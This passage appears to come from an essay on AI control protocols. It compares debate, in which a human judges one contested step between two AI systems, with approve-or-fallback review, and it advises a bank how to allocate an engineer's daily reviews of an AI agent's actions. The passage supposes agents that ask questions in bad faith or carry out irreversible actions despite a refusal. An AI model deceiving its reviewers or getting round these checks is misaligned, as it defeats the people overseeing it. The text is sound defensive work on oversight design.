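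Debate would rank low by the number of real queries, even with a person as judge during use. The person gets no question unless B objects, and may then rule on only one step before the verifier determines the winner. This resembles the approve-or-fallback design, which fits none of the three classes. Yet that one ruling can expose an error anywhere in a million steps, because an opponent with a reason to find the error chose the question. Debate thus replaces the assumption that the machine asks in good faith with competition between two machines, at least one of which must still be honest.

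The number of real queries is therefore a poor way to rank control protocols by safety. The bank would do better to decide what it needs the engineer's 960 daily reviews for. Plans and doubtful cases of consent call for a conversation with the engineer, who knows what the bank wants. Routine commands can go to an automatic reviewer, which the bank should test regularly with planted errors. For irreversible actions, the bank could require the engineer's approval and have its own systems, not the agent, enforce any refusal.
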